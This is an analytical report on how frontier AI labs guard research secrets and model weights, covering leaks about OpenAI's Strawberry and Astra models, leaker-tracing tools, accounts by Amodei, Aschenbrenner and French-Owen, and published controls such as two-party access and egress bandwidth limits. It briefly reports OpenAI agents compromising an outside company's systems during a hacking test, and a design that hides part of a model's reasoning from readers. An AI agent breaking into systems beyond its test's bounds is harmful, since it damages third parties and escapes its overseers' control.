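OpenAI's Astra model is more informative, because a later investigation gave some indication of who knew about its design. The model's name was already public when one of its techniques leaked. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) covered OpenAI's own announcement in August, and Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported tighter restrictions on testing it. In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described an innovation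 that improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its "thinking". Begeek's *OpenAI : Astra inquiète déjà les chercheurs en sécurité de l’IA* (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth. Such a model runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing text, so part of its reasoning never appears in words.

Academic researchers had already published work on recurrent depth, so rivals who learned the name could look up the papers, much as they could after the comparison with STaR. The Astra leak revealed more, because it identified a specific design choice in a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI then suspected three safety researchers of passing details of its internal model designs to an outsider. It must have thought they had such details, so knowledge of the designs had apparently spread beyond the people building the models.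 That needn't have broken a need-to-know rule, because someone who studies whether humans can follow a model's reasoning has a good reason to know that part of it will be invisible.

### Finding the source

OpenAI has also tried to identify leakers. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Izmailov had worked on reasoning, but The Information wrote that it was unclear what either man had leaked, so there is no good basis for connecting the dismissals with Q*. The dismissals did not end the leaks, as Reuters saw the Strawberry document the following month.

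By early 2026, OpenAI had reportedly automated part of its search for leakers. The original report, Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* in The Information, relies on one source. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, security staff give the text of a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists the people who had access to them. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and its article includes no reply from the company. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI uses ChatGPT to identify internal leakers by analyzing employee data* (2026) does not mention that the report relies on one source and treats the tool as an established fact.

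Such a tool is more useful when fewer people have access to the leaked information. In 2025, former employees said that everyone at OpenAI, then a company of 3,000 people, constantly discussed their work on Slack (Palazzolo, *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*). If the leaked fact was in a channel open to all of them, the tool would return 3,000 names. For a fact known only to a tent of 20 people, it would return a list short enough for an investigator to interview everyone on it in a week.

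Dividing a secret narrows the search for a leaker further. In the invented firm from the first section, 20 people know each of five secrets, and three of them know all five. An article that reveals one secret leaves 20 suspects, and one that reveals two leaves three if the same person leaked both. But reporters often combine several sources, and 17 × 17 = 289 pairs of people who know one secret each could have supplied the same information.

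Even a short list of people with access doesn't identify the leaker. Access records show who could have opened a file, but not who heard about its contents over lunch or saw a demonstration as an outsider. If one person in a tent of 20 talked to a reporter, the records don't distinguish that person from the other 19. Knowing that there are only 20 suspects may still discourage people from talking, which would make tenting and tracing more effective together than separately. There is no public evidence on how large this effect is.

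The Astra investigation went beyond the company's own systems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI treated the September article as a possible leak and tried to find its source. Security staff asked Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni to unlock their personal phones and then to show them their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A tool that searches Slack and company email can't read Signal chats, and some of the messages had reportedly been set to disappear.

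OpenAI dismissed the three on 1 October 2026, and they responded with a public letter defending their conduct. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. That accusation is separate from the leak of the Astra story to a reporter, although OpenAI's search for the reporter's source led it to them.

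### Did the secrecy fail?

It is easy to argue that OpenAI failed to keep the project secret. Within ten months the press knew both of its names, its purpose, a list of planned uses, the stage of training involved and the approximate launch date. Two of the August sources were involved in the project, so the leaks went beyond rumours among people who had been kept out. If OpenAI wanted to hide that it was working on reasoning, it had failed before the model was named Strawberry.

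However, the press did not report how the model was trained, and an algorithmic secret is worth more to a rival than a product plan. A company may reasonably let people discuss what a model does if that helps it keep secret how the model works. The Reuters source's account and the reported internal restrictions around o1 both suggest that OpenAI was protecting the method in particular.

But the method might have stayed out of the press even if half the company had known it. Most newspaper readers want to know whether a model is dangerous and when they can use it, and very few want the details of its reward function. A source worried about safety can explain the concern without those details. Suppose a training method stays out of the press 98% of the time when few employees know it, and 90% of the time when many do (again, invented numbers). Someone who thought these two cases equally likely,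 and then saw nothing about the method in the press, should raise their estimate that few employees knew it from 50% to only 52%.

Techniques do sometimes leak. On 4 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5, The Information published an article on "universal verifiers", a training technique it called OpenAI's secret weapon. That article and the Astra story make it harder to treat Strawberry as typical. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's restrictions had weakened by then or reporters had become more interested in methods.

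Counting leaks doesn't settle the question either, because nobody outside knows how many secrets there were. If reporters have learned of five restricted projects, that would be a terrible record for secrecy if there were six in total, but a rather good one if there were 50. Some leaks also have little to do with which employees knew what. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a blog post about its unreleased Claude Mythos model, and then some of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake required a disloyal employee, though both reveal something about Anthropic's checks before publication.

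The most important gap in the public evidence is whether anyone stole the o1 recipe. A spy or rival who obtained it would have had every reason to keep quiet, so the newspaper coverage would have been the same either way. A competing model released a few months later wouldn't settle the question, because a company can also work out a method for itself. The Free Press Journal article mentions that an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where the company's executives met was arrested shortly before the three dismissals. If the accusation is true, anything the bug picked up could have reached a competitor without being reported in the press.

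## What named executives and former employees have said

When a source is named, readers can see what job the person held and when, and can judge what they had to gain by talking, instead of relying on a newspaper for this as they must with an unnamed insider. Anthropic's chief executive gave what is probably the clearest description of need-to-know at a frontier lab by a named speaker, almost two years before the Financial Times wrote about tenting at OpenAI.

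### Amodei on compute multipliers

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic had kept the design of its Claude models from leaking when competitors had been less successful. Amodei answered that Anthropic told people about a given compute multiplier only if they needed to know, so a very small number of employees could leak every secret and a larger number could leak one. He said the company had introduced these measures over the previous few months, and he urged other labs to do the same.

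Amodei compared the arrangement to those of intelligence services and resistance cells. The comparison to resistance cells is loose, because their members often don't know who belongs to other cells, so a prisoner can identify few people. Anthropic had about 150 employees, who presumably had a fair idea of who worked on what, even if the company hid the content of a project from them. Intelligence services are a closer match, though they enforce need-to-know rules with clearances and criminal law. Amodei did not explain who decided what an employee needed to know, or what happened when someone changed teams.

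The timing he gave is plausible. According to *Jason Clinton*, a Databricks conference biography, Clinton became Anthropic's first chief information security officer in April 2023, four months before the interview, after leading infrastructure security for Google's Chrome browser. Amodei mentioned a head of security who had come from Chrome, but didn't credit him with the idea.

As a rule of thumb, Amodei also told Patel that if a company has 1,000 people and everyone knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy as well. He did not estimate each person's chance of leaking, but at 0.46%, a company of that size would have a 99% chance of having at least one leaker. At the same rate, Anthropic, with its 150 people, would have had about a 50% chance.

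As chief executive, Amodei could see the whole policy, which an employee inside one compartment could not. He also had an interest in sounding careful, because Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it win customers and recruits. But when Patel asked whether Anthropic could keep a state from stealing the weights of Claude 2, he made the unflattering admission that a state would succeed if it made the theft its top priority. Anthropic wanted an attack to cost more than training a comparable model, but had not yet reached that goal. This admission doesn't undercut the need-to-know rule, which protects ideas rather than weights.

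Later in the interview, Amodei explained why companies say so little about security. Labs can compete openly over safety research and use it to attract staff, but they have to do much of their security work quietly. He suggested that people could judge a company by its visible leaks. That would work if a model's weights turned up on a file-sharing site, but not if a rival stole an idea and quietly used it, a possibility he had raised a moment earlier.

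### Small secrets worth a lot of money

By March 2025 Amodei sounded more worried about the theft of ideas. At a public Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, but he did not describe any actual theft.

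The price is plausible. A method that cuts 10% off the cost of a $1 billion training run saves $100 million the first time a lab uses it, and Amodei told the audience that runs were reaching such sums. He also estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold each year. Suppose, for illustration, that this gain came from 15 separate methods, each equivalent to 10% more computing power. Together they would be equivalent to about 4.2 times the computing power (1.1^15), so a rival who stole one method would gain only 10% and would need all 15 to gain a full year of progress.

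This is a good reason to compartmentalize compute multipliers one by one, but it also shows a limit of the approach. Part of a recipe may be useless without the rest, but a compute multiplier can be useful by itself, so each leak harms the lab even if the other methods stay secret. Somebody also has to combine the methods in the code for the final training run, and anyone who can read that code may be able to read all of them, even without having attended a meeting about any of them.

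Amodei had a political purpose at the event. He was describing a plan in which Anthropic asked the Trump administration for help against industrial espionage and defended export controls on advanced chips. The threat of espionage directly supports the request for help. It arguably supports the export controls too, because a country that steals the ideas is still held back if it can't buy the chips.

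He also acknowledged that evening that OpenAI had produced reasoning models first and that Anthropic had since made its own. OpenAI had released o1 only about six months earlier, so its secrecy around Strawberry's method evidently did not delay Anthropic for long after that, whatever its effect before the release.

### Whether the rule outlasted the small company

Anthropic has grown far beyond 150 people, and need-to-know gets harder to apply as a company grows, because more employees work across teams and can make a reasonable case for knowing several secrets at once. Amodei described the rule in 2023, so his account can't establish that Anthropic still follows it.

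Clinton, now Anthropic's deputy security chief, has since written about a related problem, the AI agents that work alongside staff. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton writes that Claude produces about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Amodei stated his rule in terms of people. An agent that can read several restricted projects could carry a method from one to another without any employee deciding to share it, unless Anthropic limits each agent's access as strictly as it limits its staff's.

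In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) also warns other security chiefs against simply refusing when staff ask to use agents, because employees will then adopt them without approval and nobody will be able to monitor their use. He is writing about tools rather than research secrets, but a need-to-know rule also depends on refusing people, and they could get around it in a similar way. A researcher who can't get an answer through the approved channel may ask a friend at lunch.

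### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for about a year on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He could see how documents circulated within a safety team and how managers responded to complaints, but he did not run security and knew the other labs only from outside.

In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo the year before about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, this angered the company's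 leadership, and human resources gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a different document. It contained his ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, and he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He told Patel that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year plan for his team.

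Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* makes a stronger claim than Leopold Aschenbrenner himself did. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the main charge against him was an alleged leak, and that OpenAI fired him instead of warning him again because it had already warned him over his security memo.

OpenAI told the New York Times that the dismissal had no connection with the memo, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). This contradicts Aschenbrenner's account of the same decision. His account is much more detailed, but that is weak evidence in its favor because OpenAI can hardly discuss a personnel case in public. A record of what OpenAI told him at the dismissal would help settle the matter.

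Accounts also differ on the order of events. Morris writes that a breach at OpenAI, which the company disclosed to its staff in April 2023, led Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board. Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo before the incident and sent it to the board afterwards, so the two versions could be compatible. But he had been at OpenAI for only about a year when it dismissed him in April 2024. If he wrote the memo weeks before the breach Morris describes, he would have written it in his first days there or even earlier, which seems unlikely. He may have meant another incident. According to a footnote to the interview, an item it once linked to was the wrong one, but the footnote does not identify the right one.

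Morris also reports, citing The Information, that he allegedly leaked to journalists, though that outlet's first story did not specify what he had leaked. He says he shared the document with researchers.

The dispute was about what he told outsiders, but it also revealed that he, a member of a safety team, knew enough about a planned computing cluster to mention it in a brainstorming document. This is weak evidence that hardware plans circulated fairly widely inside OpenAI in 2023, although he may have needed the information for his work.

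Aschenbrenner said that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was entirely normal at OpenAI at the time. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 gave a similar defense. Dismissed employees have a reason to describe the old rules as loose, but two similar accounts given two and a half years apart make it more likely that OpenAI never made clear what staff could share.

### How easy the secrets were to steal

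Aschenbrenner's wider criticism was that the labs protected their ideas badly. When Patel asked how hard it would be to steal the newest training methods, he replied that it was "all extremely easy". He thought people paid too little attention to algorithmic secrets, and that the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, were hardly worth stealing.

He did think that private companies could do much better. Quantitative trading firms have similar secrets, he argued, and their advantages often last for years, even though a trader could give away most of a firm's advantage in an hour's call with a competitor. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A trading firm can keep a method to itself indefinitely, whereas an AI lab sells access to what its methods produce, and its researchers come from a field that until recently published nearly everything.

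He expected company measures to fail against a determined state. Staff would need to work in secure rooms and pass intensive clearance checks, with the computers cut off from outside networks. He thought this would take a government project, and he and Amodei mostly agreed on this.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both cited the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that Szilard had partly inspired him to show his own early essay on scaling to only a few people. Aschenbrenner described how Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Germany, which had ruled graphite out, went on with heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this mattered. Because Fermi's silence kept the result from outsiders, the example supports not publishing but offers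 little guidance on how much a lab should hide from its own scientists.

Patel objected that a simple idea would soon occur to somebody else. Aschenbrenner replied that a lead of even six months could be decisive once AI was doing AI research. The value of such a lead is central to the case for compartmentalization generally, because the practice slows a lab's own researchers and at best delays rivals. It is worthwhile only if that delay matters more than the lab's lost progress.

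Aschenbrenner had something to gain from being believed. According to Fortune (2025), he published a widely read essay on the future of AI two months after his dismissal, then turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. The fund would benefit if investors accepted his forecasts of rapid progress. It had less to gain from his account of OpenAI's security, where his anger at the company is the likelier source of bias. He also told Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign the nondisclosure agreement required to receive it.

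Speaking as an outsider, he guessed that Google DeepMind had the best security of any AI lab because it could rely on its parent company's infrastructure, but he also said that DeepMind placed itself at level zero on its own scale from zero to four. The scale ranks the protection of model weights, so even if he was right about the score, it doesn't show which DeepMind researchers may know about a colleague's work.

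### French-Owen on daily work at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build the coding tool Codex, had no quarrel with OpenAI. He joined in May 2024, when the company had a little over 1,000 employees, and it had more than 3,000 when he left. He published a long blog post on 15 July 2025, a few weeks after leaving, which Gizmodo covered in *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*.

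Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* quotes him calling OpenAI "a very secretive place". He also wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Gizmodo takes "anyone" to mean people outside the company. That is more natural than the literal reading, which would include colleagues, because he was an engineer whose own team was building a product together.

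His description of access is about Slack, the messaging service OpenAI used for nearly all its business; he received about ten emails in his whole time there. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* reports that some workspaces required permission to enter and that OpenAI closely guarded its revenue and spending figures. Gizmodo goes further, describing information as "strictly compartmentalized" behind layers of permissions. The more modest version is probably safer. Most large companies restrict some workspaces and keep financial figures from ordinary staff, and they can do both without anything like a tent.

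French-Owen also often read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. So OpenAI kept some plans from most of its staff, and the people who knew about them, or outsiders they had told, talked to reporters.

Other parts of his account suggest that OpenAI was fairly open. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and other people joined those that looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before OpenAI chose to launch one. He attributed this duplication to the company's habit of letting people act on their own initiative, though secrecy between teams could also produce it. People must have been allowed to hear about projects in order to join them, so this part of OpenAI, at least, can't have been under strict tenting.

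He had little reason to damage OpenAI and perhaps some reason to stay on good terms with it. His position limits his evidence more than his motives do. As an engineer on Codex, he could describe how a product team ordinarily worked, but he might never have learned how a restricted research project chose its members.

AI assistants may since have changed how information moves through those Slack workspaces. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that many employees connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and that people dislike it when a colleague's assistant contacts them for help. Brockman was talking about manners rather than security, but under tenting, staff must judge whom they are talking to, which is harder when the question comes from software acting for a colleague.

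### Different years, different assets

Amodei said that compartmentalization made Anthropic's secrets harder to leak, and Aschenbrenner said that stealing secrets from the labs was extremely easy. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing a recent rule at one small company, and Aschenbrenner's direct experience was of another company that had apparently not adopted it as thoroughly. But they disagreed about ordinary commercial spying, which Aschenbrenner thought no lab could resist, while Amodei considered Anthropic's security very good for its size. Neither offered a test result, and Aschenbrenner had no inside knowledge of Anthropic.

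His criticism of OpenAI is also consistent with the later reports of tenting. He left in April 2024, and the changes that the Financial Times described began that summer. They may have been a response to the kind of weakness he criticized, although nothing public connects them with his memo. The 2025 reports don't refute what he said about OpenAI's security in 2023, nor is his testimony evidence that it was poor in 2025.

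French-Owen was at OpenAI when it was finishing o1 and when, according to the Financial Times, its restrictions were tightest. He remembers an improvising, rather chaotic company, which doesn't contradict that report because o1 was a restricted research project and Codex was a product. He also called the company's main backend software "a bit of a dumping ground". This fits the Reuters story about a shared repository that let employees look up unrelated projects, and suggests that OpenAI could restrict a Slack workspace while leaving much of its code open.

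Jerry Tworek, who joined OpenAI in 2019 when it had about 30 employees, worked on its most famous secret, the reasoning project that ran from Q* to o1. The Decoder reports that after leaving, he said he wanted to do riskier research than OpenAI now allowed, and complained that all the major AI companies were building nearly identical technology. If he is right, secrecy has not kept the labs' methods different for long. That doesn't necessarily mean information leaked from their internal compartments, since researchers read the same papers and often move between labs.

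## What the companies say they have in place

The companies' published security documents are more specific than their executives have been in interviews, but nearly all the detail is about model weights. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic adopted the stricter protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

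Anthropic said in its announcement that it had more than 100 security controls. It explained only a few at any length: a second person's approval for access to the model weights, stricter rules for changing code, a list of approved programs for staff machines, and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

### Two people for the weights

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. The employee then has to give a reason, and a second person has to authorize the request at the time it is made. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

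Time-limited access restrains employees who work with the weights, and anyone who has taken over their accounts. It also gives the security team less to monitor. If 50 engineers had permanent access, to use invented numbers, the team would have to monitor 1,200 hours of possible access a day. If the engineers instead made three requests a day in total, and each permission lasted two hours, the team would have to monitor only six hours.

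How well the control works depends on the second person. If that person approves nearly all plausible requests without asking questions, an intruder with a plausible story will usually get in. In its description, Anthropic does not specify whether the approver is a teammate, a manager or a member of the security staff. A teammate can judge whether a request makes sense but may not want to annoy a friend by questioning it. Security staff would be willing to question anyone, but may not understand the request.

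The rule was probably not new in 2025. Anthropic had discussed it in a July 2023 post, and its 2025 report mentions "continued use of two-party control" and describes a system that automates the requirement. That makes it one of the better-documented controls at any lab. But it does not limit knowledge of how a model was made, because an engineer whose request a colleague turns down can still go to a meeting about the training recipe.

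### Code changes and staff laptops

A dishonest engineer who can't get approval might try to alter the software that enforces it. Anthropic's rules for changing code, known as change management, make this harder in the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Engineers must sign every change with a cryptographic key, which ties the change to one account and exposes any later tampering. Designated teams own the most critical code, and some changes need additional reviewers before they take effect.

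Anthropic presents these rules mainly as a defense against supply chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts the tools or software libraries a company uses. The rules restrain its own engineers just as much, since a malicious change looks the same whether it comes from an employee or from an outsider using the employee's account.

In 2025 Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so if it still reviews changes, it must often be checking its own work and could overlook a flaw it missed when writing the code.

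Change management controls who may alter code, not who may read it. It works slightly against compartmentalization, because reviewers have to read a change to judge it, and each additional reviewer is one more person who knows what the code does. If a lab applied these rules to the code behind a compute multiplier, sabotage would become harder, but a few more people would know the secret.

Anthropic uses "binary allowlisting" on staff machines, which means the machines run only approved software. A second tool monitors them for signs of an attack. If an employee opens a malicious attachment that tries to install a program, allowlisting blocks the program before it can steal login details that the attacker could use to look for the weights. Anthropic claims only that the combination of the two tools blocks less sophisticated malware. A more skilled attacker might do the same thing using programs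 that are already approved.

The report treats allowlisting as protection for weights, but allowlisting may well be the most useful of these controls for protecting ideas. A researcher's laptop can't conveniently hold a large model's weights, but it can easily hold notes, code and chat messages about how to train one. Allowlisting helps keep outsiders away from this material. It also restrains employees from installing unapproved tools, but it doesn't stop them from reading a colleague's document in an approved browser.

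### What a bandwidth limit can and can't stop

Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls limit how fast data can leave the secure systems where its model weights are stored. If outgoing traffic looks unusual, the security systems can block it. The company considers these controls its most distinctive, since its others are mostly standard practice at security-conscious organizations.

In May 2025 Anthropic described the control as "preliminary" and did not publish the size of the limit it had in place. It expected the limits would eventually be so low that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company.

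The 200-day figure for Dean's estimate of 2 terabytes is based on the thief using the whole daily allowance. A real thief would have to share it with the company's customers and avoid attracting attention. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the secure systems may send out 100 gigabytes a day, of which legitimate traffic uses 90. A thief who took the remaining 10 gigabytes each day would need 100 days. If the security team notices more than 2 gigabytes of extra traffic a day, a careful thief would need 500 days, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one.

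| What the thief copies (all figures invented) | Size | At 10 GB a day | At 2 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 500 days |
| The weights at a quarter of the precision | 250 GB | 25 days | 125 days |
| The training code | 0.1 GB | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| A one-line equation | 100 bytes | Under 1 millisecond | About 4 milliseconds |

The thief can shorten the transfer by storing each number in the weights less precisely, which makes the copy smaller but somewhat less capable. The transfer would still take weeks or months, during which someone might notice. The equation would be gone before anyone could react. To delay its theft by 100 days, the company would have to limit all outgoing traffic to one byte a day, which would make its service far too slow for customers.

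The limit helps protect the weights even after other controls have failed. If a colleague approves a dishonest employee's request, two-party control no longer helps, but the limit still slows the copying. Anthropic also found that suspicious transfers became easier to detect, because introducing the limit forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems. A transfer of a few kilobytes of text would probably still be hard to detect.

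The company added that it might eventually have to keep "model weights and other key assets" on networks with no outside connection. Those other assets could include research secrets.

### Permissions, exceptions and partners

Anthropic summarizes many of its other controls in a few words each. The closest to need-to-know is "role-based access with least privilege", which gives each account only the permissions that the person's job requires. Whether this divides up knowledge depends on how narrowly a company defines the jobs. A single "researcher" role would let everyone in research open the same files, while a separate role for each restricted project would in effect create compartments. Anthropic doesn't explain how it defines these roles, and it lists the measure among those that protect weights and critical systems.

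The report also mentions layered office security, procedures for guests, automated alerts and honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake file or server, that nobody has a legitimate reason to access. It could detect an employee looking for other people's secrets as well as an outside hacker, but it doesn't prevent snooping.

In May 2025 these controls did not yet apply everywhere. Anthropic's list of continuing work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems must have been exempt. Such exemptions matter because, if they cover the few administrators whose work the controls would slow most, they may cover the people with the widest access.

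Anthropic also excluded some threats from what it set out to stop, including insiders who can request access to the systems that process weights. In its announcement, the company promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats". At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs.

People outside Anthropic may also have access, because the company's models also run on partners' computers. Anthropic writes that these partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but the report doesn't describe how each partner meets this requirement. Partners may pose less of a risk to algorithmic secrets, since a cloud administrator who copied a model's weights wouldn't have heard the discussions that led to its design.

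The report contains very little about protecting ideas. Anthropic writes that its wider security program includes "protection of non-model-weight IP", in a list with cloud infrastructure and customer data. The report also mentions intellectual property theft as a possible outcome of an attack. Neither passage explains which employees may see a new training method or who decides. The report doesn't mention the need-to-know rule for compute multipliers that Amodei had described two years earlier.

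The report is also a year and a half old, and in it Anthropic reserved the right to turn off the protections if it concluded that the model didn't need them. Anthropic states on its voluntary commitments page that the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 covers how it protects model weights.

### Amodei's statement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's security was not yet good enough for its next model. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". Amodei added that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*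 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph in full.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic is replacing some of the outside software it depends on with its own code, to make the weights harder to steal. This is the most concrete security measure in the coverage, though it is still in progress. It addresses the supply chain attacks that Anthropic worried about in 2025, since an attacker can't corrupt a supplier's product that the company no longer uses. It has no obvious bearing on what staff know, except that Anthropic will have more private code to look after.

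Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited its use while the company tested it and strengthened its monitoring. This was less like compartmentalization than it sounds, because it kept some employees from using a finished model but not from learning how it worked. An employee who had helped design the model could have known everything about it and still been barred from using it. The purpose was to guard against what the model, or somebody using it, might do.

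This restriction and the six-week delay applied to different models, but Johnson's article treats them as if they applied to the same one. That makes it look as though Anthropic was keeping its next model from its own staff, even though that model, whose pretraining Anthropic put off until January, did not exist yet.

Johnson also reports that the company would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. This too restricts what people do with a model. None of the measures that Deutscher and Johnson describe limits which employees may know about a piece of research.

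In one of its changes, Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". The phrase is hard to interpret because Anthropic has a need-to-know rule, so its employees don't all have the same access. An evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might never learn that a restricted project exists, while one with a research director's access would see a great deal and be another person Anthropic had to trust with its secrets.

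### OpenAI's approvals and standing privileges

OpenAI published its most detailed account of staff access, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, on 5 June 2024, almost a year before Anthropic's report. The post describes the security of the supercomputers OpenAI uses to train its models. According to *Fortifying the Foundations*, a summary of the post, a key focus was protecting sensitive assets such as unreleased model weights.

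According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI staff sign in through Microsoft's identity service, which also looks for unusual activity. The software that distributes work across the machines then restricts each account to what its role allows. OpenAI manages access through an internal service called AccessManager, which relies on approval from more than one person and on permissions that expire. Several people must also approve changes in the automated system that tests and installs new code.

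The arrangement closely resembles Anthropic's two-party control. Both restrain staff who work with the weights and intruders who have taken over their accounts. This is mildly reassuring, because two competitors with good security staff arrived at much the same answer.

OpenAI could presumably use a service like AccessManager to enforce a tent by letting only the people in it get permission to open the project's files, though software can't enforce the rule about whom a researcher may talk to. Neither summary mentions using AccessManager for tents, but the timing would fit, since the post appeared the same summer that OpenAI reportedly began to tighten its internal rules.

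The post is also compatible with the shared code repository that Reuters described. The post covers the supercomputers, and OpenAI could have applied every rule in it to those machines while its engineers looked up each other's projects elsewhere.

Later statements are vaguer. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. The phrase doesn't identify any specific control and could cover anything from background checks to software that logs downloads. In the same year, OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider risk team.

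OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) describes measures already in operation, most of which concern outside attackers. OpenAI had hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, and was using AI agents to help detect threats to its "users, systems and intellectual property". The post mentions "advanced access controls" only in connection with Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, where it describes how the company works with partners. It doesn't describe what staff may access or who approves that access.

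The simulated attacks could still reveal whether OpenAI separates its projects, because a tester who starts from one researcher's account and tries to collect as many secrets as possible will soon find out. OpenAI published no results in the post and did not say whether the testers looked for research ideas.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents compromised an outside company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. After the incident, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other things. A standing privilege is a permission that an account keeps even when nobody is using it. An attacker who takes over an account gets all of its standing privileges at once. The attacker gets much less if the account has to request each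 permission and loses it again after a few hours.

Such a change could restrict people, programs or both, and OpenAI doesn't specify which. The surrounding text is about attacks on the research environment, so OpenAI may have mainly meant the accounts that programs use. Still, it had standing privileges left to reduce, so the expiring permissions it described in 2024 had evidently not replaced all the permanent ones two years later.

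The same post describes new controls that isolate higher-risk AI workloads from the internet and from other internal networks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also briefly mentions such controls. They restrict the models much more than they limit what each employee can know.

In a document on its approach to security, OpenAI also makes a broader promise to foreign governments that might host its systems. It says it "will maintain explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models. "Will maintain" could describe existing oversight or a commitment to future oversight, so the statement is poor evidence that the control is operating. Oversight is also a form of monitoring, so it wouldn't by itself limit what staff may read.

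### Google DeepMind and its parent company

Google DeepMind's own controls are hard to distinguish from those of its parent. Google has written publicly about its corporate security for many years, including about BeyondCorp, a system that checks an employee's identity and device at each request instead of trusting everyone on the office network. Such a system presumably covers DeepMind's staff, and it would help keep outsiders away from both model weights and research documents.

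But it would protect the people who work on Google Maps in the same way, so it isn't evidence that DeepMind treats a new training method differently from any other internal document. Encryption and company-wide security certificates have the same limitation. Evidence of compartmentalization would have to be specific to DeepMind, such as a statement of who approves access to Gemini's weights or which researchers can open a restricted project's code.

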